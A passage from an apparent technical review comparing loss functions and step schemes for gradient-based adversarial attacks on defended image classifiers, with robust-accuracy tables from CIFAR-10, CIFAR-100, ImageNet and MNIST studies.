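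In Xie and colleagues' own results with PGD, MIFPE, the rescaled cross-entropy, beat the probability margin on every model but one, by 0.30 to 0.77 points. On the first WideResNet-70-16 in the table above, MIFPE left 70.82% accuracy, compared with 71.34% for the probability margin and 73.60% for ordinary cross-entropy.

The next table shows robust accuracy under each of the five losses minus robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percentage points, averaged over the models in each row. A smaller difference means a stronger attack. PGD ran for 100 steps with each loss, whereas AutoAttack takes about 4,900.

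| Models | Cross-entropy | DLR | Logit margin | Probability margin | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 models) | 3.15 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100 (8 models) | 4.33 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet without "Mixing" (10 models) | 2.52 | 2.71 | 2.16 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet "Mixing" (1 model) | 9.24 | 2.74 | 1.48 | 0.89 | 4.22 |

Changing from the logit margin to the probability margin removes about two thirds of the excess over AutoAttack on the ten ordinary ImageNet models and about a quarter on CIFAR-10. Rescaling has a larger effect on cross-entropy, turning it from the weakest loss on CIFAR into the strongest. The size of the logits evidently matters at least as much as the choice between cross-entropy and a margin.

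The "Mixing" model is the exception. PGD left 62.53% robust accuracy with MIFPE and 59.20% with the probability margin. A tester who relied on MIFPE alone would have overestimated this model's robustness by more than four points. Results were inconsistent on the similar "Mixing" model for CIFAR-10, where MIFPE was stronger than the probability margin under PGD (68.96% against 69.49%) but weaker under APGD (70.43% against 69.22%). Ordinary cross-entropy was also unusually weak on both models. The way they blend two classifiers seems to hamper cross-entropy, and rescaling seems to solve only part of the problem. Xie and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

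The paper also leaves MIFPE out of the table that compares the losses, but includes it in a later table of complete attacks. The claim that the probability margin outperforms existing losses is correct for the three in the first table, but readers have to combine the two tables to see that it doesn't hold for MIFPE.

### Other optimisers and other images

In the supplement, Xie and colleagues replaced the sign step with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square and therefore uses the gradient's size. They tested three CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models, again with 100 steps. The results for the ImageNet models, as robust accuracy in per cent, were:

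| Model, with Adam | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Probability margin | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 57.39 | 55.93 | 54.72 | 55.70 |
| Swin-B | 58.50 | 56.92 | 55.98 | 56.36 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 53.58 | 52.63 | 51.50 | 51.98 |

Every attack was weaker with Adam than with sign steps. Sriramanan and colleagues had found the same for the full GAMA attack on their TRADES model, where robust accuracy was 53.66% with their best settings for Adam and 53.29% with sign steps.

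With Adam, the probability margin stayed ahead of the logit margin on all six models, by 0.94 to 1.21 points on ImageNet and by 0.03 to 0.13 points on CIFAR-10. On the three ImageNet models it also overtook MIFPE, which had beaten it there with sign steps, so MIFPE's lead on ImageNet depends on the update rule. MIFPE's gradient grows as the top two logits approach each other, because the loss divides by the gap between them. This growth does not affect sign steps but does affect Adam's steps, which may be why the order changed.

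Xie and colleagues also tested the losses on images from outside ImageNet. They built CC1M, a set of a million captioned web images, by filtering out missing and unusual images from a larger collection. The images have no ImageNet labels, so an attack succeeds if it changes the model's original prediction. Relative robustness is the share of predictions that stay the same. For the five best ImageNet models, it was above 59% on ImageNet images and below 19% on CC1M under the full attack.

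The comparison that included AutoAttack used a random subset of images, because the whole set would have taken months. The stated size is 10,000, but all but one of the 45 percentages in the table are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that it was 5,000. The probability margin left a lower relative robustness than the logit margin on all five models, by 1.68 points on Swin-L, 1.80 on ConvNeXt-L, 2.12 on a differently trained ConvNeXt-L, 0.74 on the "Mixing" model and 0.12 on Swin-B. MIFPE beat the probability margin on three of the five, practically tied with it on Swin-B, and again did badly on the "Mixing" model (21.48% against 18.32% for the probability margin). The ranking of the losses therefore held on images that the leaderboard does not use, even though the models' robustness did not.

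The same supplement gives run times for Swin-B on one graphics card. The same number of steps took roughly the same time with each loss. PGD took 742 seconds with either margin, 766 with cross-entropy and 878 with MIFPE. An attack that alternates between losses took 688, so differences of several per cent are probably noise. MIFPE's extra 18% over the margin losses may be real, but it is small compared with the time another restart would take.

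The probability margin's advantage over the logit margin disappeared in one setting. Xie and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, on the task of choosing among the 32 captions in a batch. With a budget of 1/255, CLIP still chose correctly for 26.22% of pictures after PGD with cross-entropy, 21.92% with the logit margin, 21.90% with the probability margin and 21.32% with MIFPE. The two margins were equally close at 2/255 and 3/255. The number of classes alone does not determine the probability margin's lead, since with 32 options the lead would then have fallen between those for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The lead should depend on how much probability the model gives to options other than the top two, which Xie and colleagues did not report for any model.

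### Who ran the tests

Both direct comparisons of the probability margin with the other losses come from groups that built an attack around it. There is little sign that they favoured it by tuning it more carefully than its rivals. The loss has no setting that needs tuning, and in the weight ablation, the equal weights used in the main tables were not quite the best for plain PGD. In Xie and colleagues' full attack, equal weights were best or joint best on five of six models and within 0.02 points of the best on the sixth. The two groups also reached similar figures for CIFAR-10 four years apart, apparently independently.

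Choosing models from the top of a leaderboard is a more serious limitation. RobustBench excludes defences with vanishing gradients, so none of the 29 models is likely to saturate the probability margin as the model by Atzmon and colleagues did. The results support using the probability margin on well-behaved, adversarially trained models, but don't show that it is safe on a new defence that nobody has checked for saturation.

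Later papers come close to an independent test but don't provide one. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* includes GAMA, which has an extra term and its own step schedule. When the change to each pixel was limited, GAMA beat the logit margin on 19 of 20 CIFAR and ImageNet models, all except the one by Atzmon and colleagues, but on only one of five MNIST models. When the straight-line distance between the original and altered image was limited instead, GAMA did worse than the logit margin on all five models, by 4.9 to 7.6 points. A gap this large and consistent looks more like the result of a badly chosen step size or update rule than of the loss, but there is no run with the plain probability margin to check this.

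Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker should maximise the probability margin but should not use it directly as the loss, because this "tends to trap the process in local optima". They support this with a proof that the direction that lowers the true class's probability is only partly aligned with the one that raises the most probable wrong class's probability. Partial alignment does not imply that the search will get stuck, and none of their tables includes an attack that uses the plain probability margin as its loss.

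## Changing or combining losses during one attack

Attacks using cross-entropy and attacks using the logit margin fail on different images, so using both losses can find more errors. An attacker can run a separate attack with each loss and keep every error that either finds, or change the loss partway through a single run. Changing the loss mid-run adds no steps, and the attack continues with the second loss from the image it reached with the first.

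### When the two halves of the margin conflict

In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) traced some failures of the logit margin to its two terms. An attack can increase z_w − z_y by raising the top wrong class's logit or by lowering the true class's. These two aims conflict at pixels where brightening raises both logits or lowers both. The margin's gradient is the sum of the two terms' gradients, so the larger one determines the sign at those pixels. If the same term's gradient is larger at most of them, the attack follows that term almost alone. Ma and colleagues call this imbalanced gradients.

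They measure it with the gradient imbalance ratio:

1. Keep only the pixels where the two terms' gradients have opposite signs.
2. Sort these pixels by which term has the larger gradient.
3. In each group, add up the absolute values of the full margin's gradient.
4. Divide the larger total by the smaller.

An invented image with four pixels shows the calculation:

| Pixel | Gradient of z_w | Gradient of −z_y | Full margin |
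|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Pixel 4 doesn't count because both terms agree there. The true class's term is larger at pixels 1 and 2, which total 5. The wrong class's term is larger at pixel 3, which totals 1, so the ratio is 5.

Even when the ratio is high, the full margin's gradient is still the direction in which the margin rises fastest from the current image, but following it may not lead to an error. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a single input that starts at 0 and may move by up to 2 either way. The margin's gradient points towards +2, where the answer is still correct, while the error is at −2. The gradient of the wrong class's logit alone points towards −2.

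Something similar happens in real networks. Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on five defended CIFAR-10 models, with the same step size for every loss. On the model trained with conventional adversarial training, PGD found more errors with the full margin than with either of its terms alone. On the other four, which had much higher ratios, it found more errors by raising z_w alone than by using the full margin.

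Three of those four defences use label smoothing, which trains a model to give some probability to the wrong classes. This makes the wrong classes' logits more alike and, according to Ma and colleagues, shrinks their gradients. To test this, they trained the same network adversarially with and without smoothing. Smoothing raised robust accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under their own attack, robust accuracy was 44.70% without smoothing and 44.54% with it, so the apparent gain of almost six points came from PGD failing against the smoothed model.

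### Margin Decomposition

Their attack, Margin Decomposition, follows one term of the margin first and then the whole of it. In a run of 100 steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. For the first 20 steps, maximise either z_w or −z_y. The choice alternates from one restart to the next.
3. For the other 80 steps, maximise z_w − z_y.

The step size begins each stage at twice the budget and shrinks smoothly to zero. Ma and colleagues tested the attack on 17 defended CIFAR-10 models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the four other untargeted attacks on all 17, and on six of them it beat the best of the four by more than two points. Some of the results, in per cent:

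| Defence | Logit margin | APGD with DLR | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.12 | 52.87 | 45.07 | 36.46 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.68 | 50.54 | 39.91 | 34.19 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.50 | 46.36 | 39.39 | 36.61 |
| TRADES | 55.07 | 53.66 | 52.74 | 52.54 |

Ordinary PGD remained weak even with more computation. After 100 restarts of 400 steps each on 1,000 images, the adversarial interpolation model still had 70.70% robust accuracy.

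It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from splitting the margin, because Margin Decomposition also takes much larger early steps than the PGD attacks in the comparison. Ma and colleagues found that large first steps clearly helped. With a separate attack for each wrong class on the adversarial interpolation model, the ordinary margin with small steps left 66.30% accuracy, compared with 37.54% for Margin Decomposition and 37.53% for APGD with the targeted DLR. The DLR attack doesn't split the margin, but it also starts with steps of twice the budget.

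The order of the stages mattered less than expected if imbalance were the only problem. On the same model, the untargeted attack left 45.07% accuracy with the stages in the normal order and 47.08% with the full margin first. The first stage alone left 45.72%.

There is some evidence that the split itself helps. The 20-step test above used one step size throughout. Ma and colleagues also used their two-stage loss in SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from random queries. With the same number of queries, its success rate rose by 11 to 17 percentage points on three of the defences with high ratios. Both the split and the large steps therefore seem to help on these unusual models, but Margin Decomposition still falls more than eight points short of AutoAttack on the first model in the table.

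### GAMA's extra term

GAMA also changes its loss during the run, but gradually. To the probability margin, Sriramanan and colleagues add the squared distance between the model's current probabilities and those at the start:

L = p_w − p_y + λ · ‖p(current) − p(start)‖²

The attacker maximises this loss, so the extra term rewards any change in the output. Its weight λ starts at 50 and falls steadily to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps. After that, the loss is the plain probability margin.

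The extra term pushes each class's probability further in the direction it has already moved, in proportion to how far it has moved. Suppose the running example starts with probabilities of 0.593, 0.218, 0.179 and 0.011, and a few steps later they are 0.55, 0.225, 0.215 and 0.01. The margin puts a weight of 1 on raising the second class's probability and 0 on raising the third's. With λ = 50, the extra term adds about 0.7 to the second class's weight and 3.6 to the third's. Most of the upward push now goes to the third class, whose probability is still slightly lower than the second's but has risen far more as the pixels changed. The margin alone would give the third class no weight until it overtook the second.

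The term's weight has to shrink during the attack because the term rewards any change in the output. At λ = 50, an output that gives the true class a probability of 1 would score about 11.3, while one that gives the second class 0.41 and the true class 0.40 would score only about 3.7. An attacker who kept the weight at 50 could therefore end up making the model more confident in the right answer.

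Sriramanan and colleagues measured how much each part of their attack contributed on their TRADES model. In one run of 100 steps, adding the fading term to the probability margin lowered robust accuracy from 53.94% to 53.73%, and the full attack lowered it to 53.29%. They attribute the last improvement to a different random start, which shifts every pixel up or down by the maximum allowed amount. On that account, the fading term contributed about a third of the total gain. It did not help in ten-step runs, where they kept λ constant.

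### Alternating cross-entropy with a margin

The simplest scheme switches between standard losses. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) divides a run of PGD into equal stages, for example 50 steps of cross-entropy and then 50 of the logit margin. The attack was tested on 25 defended models, with a fixed step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget. On every model, switching from cross-entropy to the logit margin gave lower robust accuracy than either loss alone. The average drop relative to the better single loss was 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, about 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet.

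Switching from the logit margin to the DLR gained almost nothing. A switch therefore helps only if the two losses push in sufficiently different directions. Starting with the margin and finishing with cross-entropy was about 0.4 points weaker than the reverse order on the CIFAR-10 models, though still better than either loss alone. MIFPE follows the stronger order, spreading the push early in the attack and concentrating it near the boundary.

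Antoniou and colleagues' tables also show roughly where the gain comes from. The averages below cover their 15 CIFAR-10 models, and each attack takes 100 steps in total.

| Attack | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The better single loss for each model | 56.85% |
| 50 steps with each loss, both from the original image | 56.08% |
| 50 steps of cross-entropy, then 50 of the logit margin | 55.80% |
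| Cross-entropy, logit margin and DLR in turn | 55.76% |
| The same three, with large steps that shrink | 55.61% |

Two separate half-length attacks, one with each loss, achieve about three quarters of the gain from alternating the first two losses, because each loss finds errors the other misses. Continuing from the first stage's result adds another 0.28 points, and a better step schedule adds about 0.15.

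Adding the losses together worked less well. Antoniou and colleagues tried two weighted sums of cross-entropy and the logit margin. For each model, the better of the two sums improved on the better single loss by at most 0.84 points, and on four models it was worse.

They suggest that Margin Decomposition and GAMA may succeed because of the switch itself. With matched step schedules, their three-loss alternation was 0.12 points better than Margin Decomposition on average. It beat GAMA by 0.06 points on a typical model. However, they tested none of the six models on which Ma and colleagues found the largest effect, so the comparison provides little evidence about defences with strongly imbalanced gradients.

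Their toy example is meant to show the margin getting stuck where cross-entropy succeeds, but it does not work with the printed numbers. The classifier is linear, so its highest margin within the budget is easy to calculate. It is about −0.12, so neither loss can find an error. The budget would have to be about 0.5 instead of 0.4.

### The Probability Margin Attack

Xie and colleagues adapted Margin Decomposition by replacing the logits with probabilities. Their Probability Margin Attack runs for 100 steps from a single random start. The first 25 steps use one term, p_w or −p_y, as the loss, and the other 75 use the full probability margin. Dividing the 100 steps among several starts weakened the attack. Varying the length of the first stage between 15 and 35 steps changed robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points, apart from one figure that looks like a misprint.

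The first stage is more familiar than it looks. The gradient of −p_y is p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy. Since p_y is positive, a sign step on −p_y is identical to one on cross-entropy in exact arithmetic. The published pseudocode numbers the restarts from 1 and uses −p_y on odd-numbered ones. A single run therefore amounts to 25 steps of cross-entropy followed by 75 of the probability margin. (If the code counts from zero, the first stage raises p_w instead.)

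Xie and colleagues tested both margins with and without the two-stage procedure, so readers can compare the gain from the loss with the gain from the procedure. The table gives robust accuracy (%) for a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-70-16 and the average for the 11 ImageNet models.

| Attack | WideResNet-70-16 | ImageNet average |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, logit margin | 71.56 | 55.63 |
| PGD, probability margin | 71.34 | 54.28 |
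| Alternation | 70.87 | 53.85 |
| Margin Decomposition | 70.74 | 53.93 |
| Probability Margin Attack | 70.67 | 53.66 |
| AutoAttack | 70.70 | 53.54 |

On the WideResNet, switching from the logit margin to the probability margin under plain PGD gains 0.22 points. Adding the two-stage procedure gains 0.82 points with the logit margin and 0.67 with the probability margin, which reduces the difference between them to 0.07. On ImageNet, the probability margin's lead similarly shrinks from 1.35 points to 0.27. An early stage with a different loss thus provides much of the probability margin's benefit, probably because both keep the attack from settling on one wrong class too early.

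The two-stage procedure also uses its own step-size schedule, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gain. APGD also starts with equally large steps and shrinks them, yet with the probability margin it left 71.39% accuracy on the WideResNet, no better than plain PGD. The schedule may still explain the two-stage procedure's small lead over alternation, which averages 0.17 points on the CIFAR-10 models. Antoniou and colleagues gained a similar 0.15 points by changing only the step size.

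The attack is nearly as strong as AutoAttack and needs much less computation. On average, it leaves robust accuracy 0.08 points higher than AutoAttack does on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.12 on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues say that it surpasses AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models, but their table shows it ahead on two and tied on the third. On the ImageNet model Swin-B, it took 718 seconds, about 3% of the 22,328 seconds AutoAttack took.

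### A single step of cross-entropy

The smallest change of loss is in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, ESANN, April 2026), which uses cross-entropy in APGD's initialisation phase and the DLR in the main loop. The initialisation only computes the gradient at the starting point. In Croce and Hein's pseudocode for APGD, that gradient determines the first step and every later step uses a new one, so cross-entropy directs only one of the 100 steps.

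That first step is unusually important because APGD sets its size to twice the budget, the full width of each pixel's allowed range. Wherever a pixel starts, it ends up at one edge of that range, so the sign of the first gradient alone determines the image from which the attack continues with the DLR loss.

The results for a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 were as follows.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
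|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| APGD with DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Refined version | 67.44% | 275 s |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

The refined version gets within 0.15 points of targeted APGD in a seventh of the time. On all 12 models that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested, cross-entropy followed by DLR beat plain DLR, and the refined version beat both. Its largest gap to targeted APGD was 0.70 points, on a model for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

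The refined version adds a few steps with a third loss before the DLR begins. It picks the class with the tenth-highest logit and maximises the negative of the targeted DLR for that class. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the image away from the tenth class, but the denominator matters as well. For a correctly classified image, with t as the tenth class, the loss is

(z_y − z_t) / (z_y − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

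Suppose that z_y is 3, the next three logits are 2, 1.8 and 1.2, and the tenth is −1. The weights are then −1.11 for the true class, −0.67 for the tenth, 0.89 each for the third and fourth, and zero for the second. In effect, these steps raise the logits of the third and fourth classes, which are not part of the ordinary margin.

The attack stops using this loss once the choice of tenth class stabilizes. It tracks the share of images in a batch whose tenth class is the same as at the previous step, and switches losses at the first large jump in that share.

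Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not say whether the simpler hybrid recomputes the stored highest loss when it switches from cross-entropy to DLR. This matters because APGD returns to the image with the highest loss whenever it halves the step. Cross-entropy is never negative, and the DLR is never positive for a correctly classified image. If the code keeps the initial cross-entropy as the highest loss, no correctly classified image can replace the starting image, and every halving returns the search to it. Part of the gain could then come from these accidental restarts. The reverse order does not have this problem, and starting with a single step of DLR still lowered robust accuracy by 0.73 points compared with pure cross-entropy, so the first step does seem to matter.

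Xie and colleagues tested the same WideResNet-28-10 and got 67.46% with alternation, 67.42% with Margin Decomposition and 67.33% with the Probability Margin Attack. The two papers' figures for ordinary APGD differ by up to 0.09 points, so these schemes and the refined hybrid are practically equal.

### Several losses at once

*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimises up to eight losses together. The eight include cross-entropy, the logit margin, the DLR and four formulas that earlier researchers found by automated search. The attack maintains a small set of altered images instead of one, usually with fewer images than losses. Each image can then specialise in some of the losses.

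The objective works in two stages. For each loss, take the highest value that any image in the set reaches. Then take the lowest of these values and try to raise it. Suppose image A scores 2.0, 0.1 and 0.5 on three losses and image B scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The best values are 2.0, 0.8 and 0.5, so the attack works on the third loss, using image A. As abrupt switches would make the search oscillate, Guo and colleagues replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations:

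g = −μ · log Σᵢ ( Σₖ exp(fᵢ(δₖ)/μ) )⁻¹

Here fᵢ is the i-th loss, δₖ is the change that produces the k-th image, and μ controls the smoothing. APGD then maximises g over the whole set.

The formula weights the losses equally, but their different scales make their influence unequal. In the running example, cross-entropy is 0.523, the logit margin −1 and the DLR −0.833. With a single image, these three losses and μ = 1, cross-entropy receives 11% of the weight in the gradient, the logit margin 48% and the DLR 41%. Adding a constant to one loss would change these shares, though it would not affect an attack that uses that loss alone.

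Guo and colleagues report that the eight-loss version beats running eight separate attacks, one for each loss, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also looked at which losses each image ended up being used for and chose three of the eight on that basis, and this three-loss version performed well too. Because each step needs a gradient for every image in the set, 100 steps of this attack take more computation than 100 steps of an alternating one.

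### What an ensemble adds

An ensemble such as AutoAttack runs complete attacks separately. This finds errors that a single attack misses and, as Croce and Hein point out, makes the test more reliable when one attack fails badly on a particular model.

On well-behaved models, adding a second attack helps little when the first is already strong. Xie and colleagues paired the Probability Margin Attack with each of 16 others on ten CIFAR-10 models. Adding PGD with cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points, as one would expect if the first stage already follows cross-entropy. The most effective addition was targeted APGD with the targeted DLR loss, which lowered robust accuracy by 0.15 points on average.

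The recommended pair of the Probability Margin Attack and targeted APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points, in about a quarter of the time. Targeted APGD, which runs nine times per image, takes most of that time. On the WideResNet-70-16, robust accuracy was 70.67% under the Probability Margin Attack alone, about 70.6% under the pair, and 70.56% under all 17 attacks together. Adding the other 16 attacks to the Probability Margin Attack therefore produced 11 more errors among 10,000 images.

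The CIFAR-10 "Mixing" model was an exception. Its robust accuracy fell from 68.43% with the Probability Margin Attack to 67.91% with the pair and 67.07% with all 17 attacks. The last figure is 0.99 percentage points below AutoAttack's 68.06%.

Unusual defences can also require attacks beyond the pair that needs less compute. On a defence that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy of 39.99% with cross-entropy, 32.34% with the targeted DLR, 79.28% with FAB and 20.44% with the gradient-free Square Attack. The four together reduced it to 18.50%.

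## Targeted attacks and attacks that seek the smallest perturbation

The comparisons so far accept any wrong answer and any change within the budget. Carlini and Wagner gave their attacker a different task in 2016: make the model predict one particular wrong class, the target, with the smallest possible change to the image. They turned this into a single sum to minimise:

distance from the original + c · f(altered image)

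Here f is a loss that should be zero or negative exactly when the model predicts the target, and the positive constant c weights the loss relative to the distance. Because the attacker minimises the sum, the losses in this comparison have the opposite sign from those in earlier sections.

A small example shows what c does. Suppose the target's logit is 2 below the leading class's, and moving the image a distance d in the best direction closes the gap by d. With squared distance and a logit margin cut off at zero, the attacker minimises d² + c · max(2 − d, 0). If c is 1, the best d is 0.5 and the attack fails. If c is 4 or more, the best d is exactly 2, where the two logits are equal. A larger c doesn't move the image further because, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* points out, the margin term is zero once the target's logit is the largest, and only the distance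 is left to reduce. Cross-entropy has no cut-off. With two classes, the best d is 2 when c is 8 and about 4.35 when c is 100, which is more than twice as far as necessary.

The right c differs from image to image, so Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search for the smallest value that works, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each round. In a trial with the logit margin on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. This extra distance, which the example above doesn't predict, arises because a large c makes the first steps reduce the loss without limiting the distance, and the optimisation then settles on a worse solution.

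### Seven losses on MNIST

The comparison covered 1,000 cases on an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier. In the table, t is the target class and r is the highest-scoring other class. Softplus(x) is log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of max(x, 0). Each cell gives the success rate and mean straight-line distance for the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest one.

| Loss to minimise | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
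|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy towards the target | 100%, 2.46 | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 7.76 |
| max(p_r − p_t, 0) | 80%, 4.55 | 44%, 3.22 | 18%, 2.93 |
| softplus(p_r − p_t) − log 2 | 77%, 4.54 | 44%, 3.47 | 17%, 3.09 |
| max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | 86%, 5.01 | 55%, 4.03 | 24%, 3.55 |
| −log(2p_t − 2), as printed | 100%, 1.97 | 100%, 3.58 | 100%, 6.42 |
| max(z_r − z_t, 0) | 100%, 1.94 | 100%, 3.47 | 100%, 6.03 |
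| softplus(z_r − z_t) − log 2 | 100%, 1.96 | 100%, 3.53 | 100%, 6.20 |

The mean distances include only successful attacks, which makes losses that often fail look better than they are. The probability margin's mean distance falls from 4.55 to 2.93 as the targets get harder, because the difficult cases drop out of the average. Among the losses that always succeeded, the logit margin needed the smallest changes and cross-entropy the largest. Carlini and Wagner reported the same order on CIFAR-10 and built their attacks on the logit margin.

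They prefer the logit margin because it changes at a steadier rate than the probability, so one value of the constant c can suit the whole search. Between an original image and an adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. A loss based on that probability needs a very large c to start moving the image. For max(0.5 − p_t, 0), the average c was a million. Once the image leaves the flat region, the gradient grows exponentially, and with the same c the loss term overwhelms the distance term.

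This explains why the losses on probabilities failed so often. Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, but it doesn't account for that result. They report that cross-entropy's average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. Cross-entropy towards a target should behave differently, because its weight on the target's logit has size 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 when the target is improbable and about one half at the boundary.

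The printed formulas don't establish which losses the experiment used. The cross-entropy formula has a sign that would push the image away from the target. The fifth formula takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. Its natural correction, −log(2p_t), has the same gradient as −log p_t, which is ordinary cross-entropy. If the experiment used that correction for the fifth row, cross-entropy came within about 3% of the logit margin's distance on random targets. The experiment is therefore good evidence against losses on probabilities in this kind of attack, but much weaker evidence against cross-entropy.

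The probability margin failed here but did well in the later tests on defended models. This is partly because the size of the gradient matters when an attack minimizes the loss and a distance together, but not when each step uses only the gradient's sign. The MNIST network was also undefended and probably far more confident than an adversarially trained one.

An unlikely target adds another difficulty. If the target is the fourth class in the running example, where the logits are 3, 2, 1.8 and −1, the probability margin gives it only 7% of the upward push, while the second and third classes receive 51% and 42%. This spreading may help an attack that only needs some error, but an attack that needs the fourth class to win mostly raises the logits of competing classes. Cross-entropy towards the target instead puts a weight of 0.989 on the fourth class and negative weights on the other three.

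### Later searches for the smallest change

Later attacks avoid the constant. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) follows the gradient of cross-entropy but gives every step a set length. It shrinks the allowed distance when the current image fools the model and enlarges it otherwise. FMN (fast minimum-norm) adjusts the distance in a similar way but uses the difference between logits as its loss. FAB, the AutoAttack member that seeks the smallest change, treats the model as linear around the current image, uses differences between logits to estimate the nearest boundary, and moves towards it. It has no separate loss to weigh against the distance.

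Carlini and Wagner's objection to a gradient that varies in size no longer applies when the step length is set separately, so cross-entropy is a reasonable choice again. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, lists cross-entropy, the difference of logits and the DLR as the losses that most attacks now use. Comparing DDN with FMN would not show which loss is better, because the two attacks also update the image and the distance differently.

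### One search per wrong class

Carlini and Wagner say in a footnote that an untargeted attack takes less computation than attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result, but is often less accurate. MultiTargeted, by Gowal and colleagues, also attacks every wrong class in turn, within a fixed budget, using z_t − z_y as the loss for each wrong class t.

When the target is fixed, the logit margin weights the same two classes at every step, so it no longer jumps from one wrong class to another. In a deep network, the search can still stop at a local maximum, but not one caused by competition between wrong classes.

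Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD using the same amount of computation. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD had 180 random starts and MultiTargeted had 20 for each of nine classes, with 1,000 steps from every start. On MNIST, both had ten times as many starts. They tuned ordinary PGD by trying many combinations of loss, optimiser and step size, but used one fixed setting for MultiTargeted. The last column shows MultiTargeted combined with runs that use the ordinary logit margin, which takes about 11% more computation. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

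| Model | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51 | 44.05 | 44.03 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70 | 53.07 | 53.07 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21 | 88.43 | 88.36 |

On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted with a single start per class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of starts. Ordinary PGD stopped improving as the number of starts grew, so extra starts didn't make up for the lack of a fixed target.

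The MNIST result was the opposite. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the model being far from linear within the perturbation budget, so that each class needs many starts. To test this explanation, they measured how much the gradients of the logits vary around an image. A smaller MNIST model was closer to linear by this measure, and MultiTargeted did better on it, as expected.

The number of searches grows with the number of classes. With 100 steps and one start per class, a full attack takes 900 gradient computations per image on CIFAR-10, 9,900 on CIFAR-100 and 99,900 on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues suggest targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. With the top two, MultiTargeted beat ordinary PGD that used the same amount of computation on three of four CIFAR-10 models and on all three ImageNet models. AutoAttack's targeted APGD uses nine classes even on ImageNet,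 which keeps the computation manageable but can miss an error that only a search toward a lower-ranked class would find.

In the ImageNet tests, ordinary PGD showed a difference in robustness between two defences, but under MultiTargeted they were about equally robust. One defence was a standard ResNet-152 with adversarial training, and the other added blocks that remove noise from the network's internal features.

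### BETA and the choice of targeted loss

Robey and colleagues ran BETA, their class-by-class margin attack, on nine leading CIFAR-10 models, using 30 steps per class from one start. They replaced sign steps with RMSprop, an optimiser that scales each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradient. Robust accuracy under BETA was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, and 0.10 higher on average. On the strongest model, it was 70.78% with BETA and 70.69% with AutoAttack. BETA was about five times faster.

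Targeted APGD with the same number of steps and starts did slightly better than BETA on eight of the nine models, by at most 0.13 points, and tied on the other. Targeted APGD uses the targeted DLR loss and BETA uses the plain logit margin, but their update rules also differ, so BETA's results are good evidence for searching class by class but not for choosing one targeted loss over another.

Xie and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the loss. They combined their Probability Margin Attack with targeted APGD, with 100 steps for each of nine targets, and changed only the loss in the targeted part. The table compares the average robust accuracy of ten CIFAR-10 models under these combined attacks with their average under untargeted APGD alone.

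| Loss | Untargeted APGD alone | Probability Margin Attack plus targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|
| DLR | 68.54% | 67.33% |
| Logit margin | 68.39% | 67.34% |
| Probability margin | 68.16% | 67.34% |

In the untargeted attack, the probability margin leads the DLR by 0.38 points and the logit margin by 0.23. In the combined attack, the three losses are practically equal, differing by at most 0.06 points, or six images, on any single model. This is consistent with the untargeted losses differing mainly in how they choose between wrong classes, since a separate search for each class removes that choice.

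However, the combined attack can hide differences between targeted attacks, because the targeted part lowers the average by only about 0.15 points whichever loss it uses. Two targeted attacks of unequal strength could look the same if the Probability Margin Attack had already found the errors that only one of them finds. Xie and colleagues do not report results for targeted APGD on its own.

### Making an example that fools a second model

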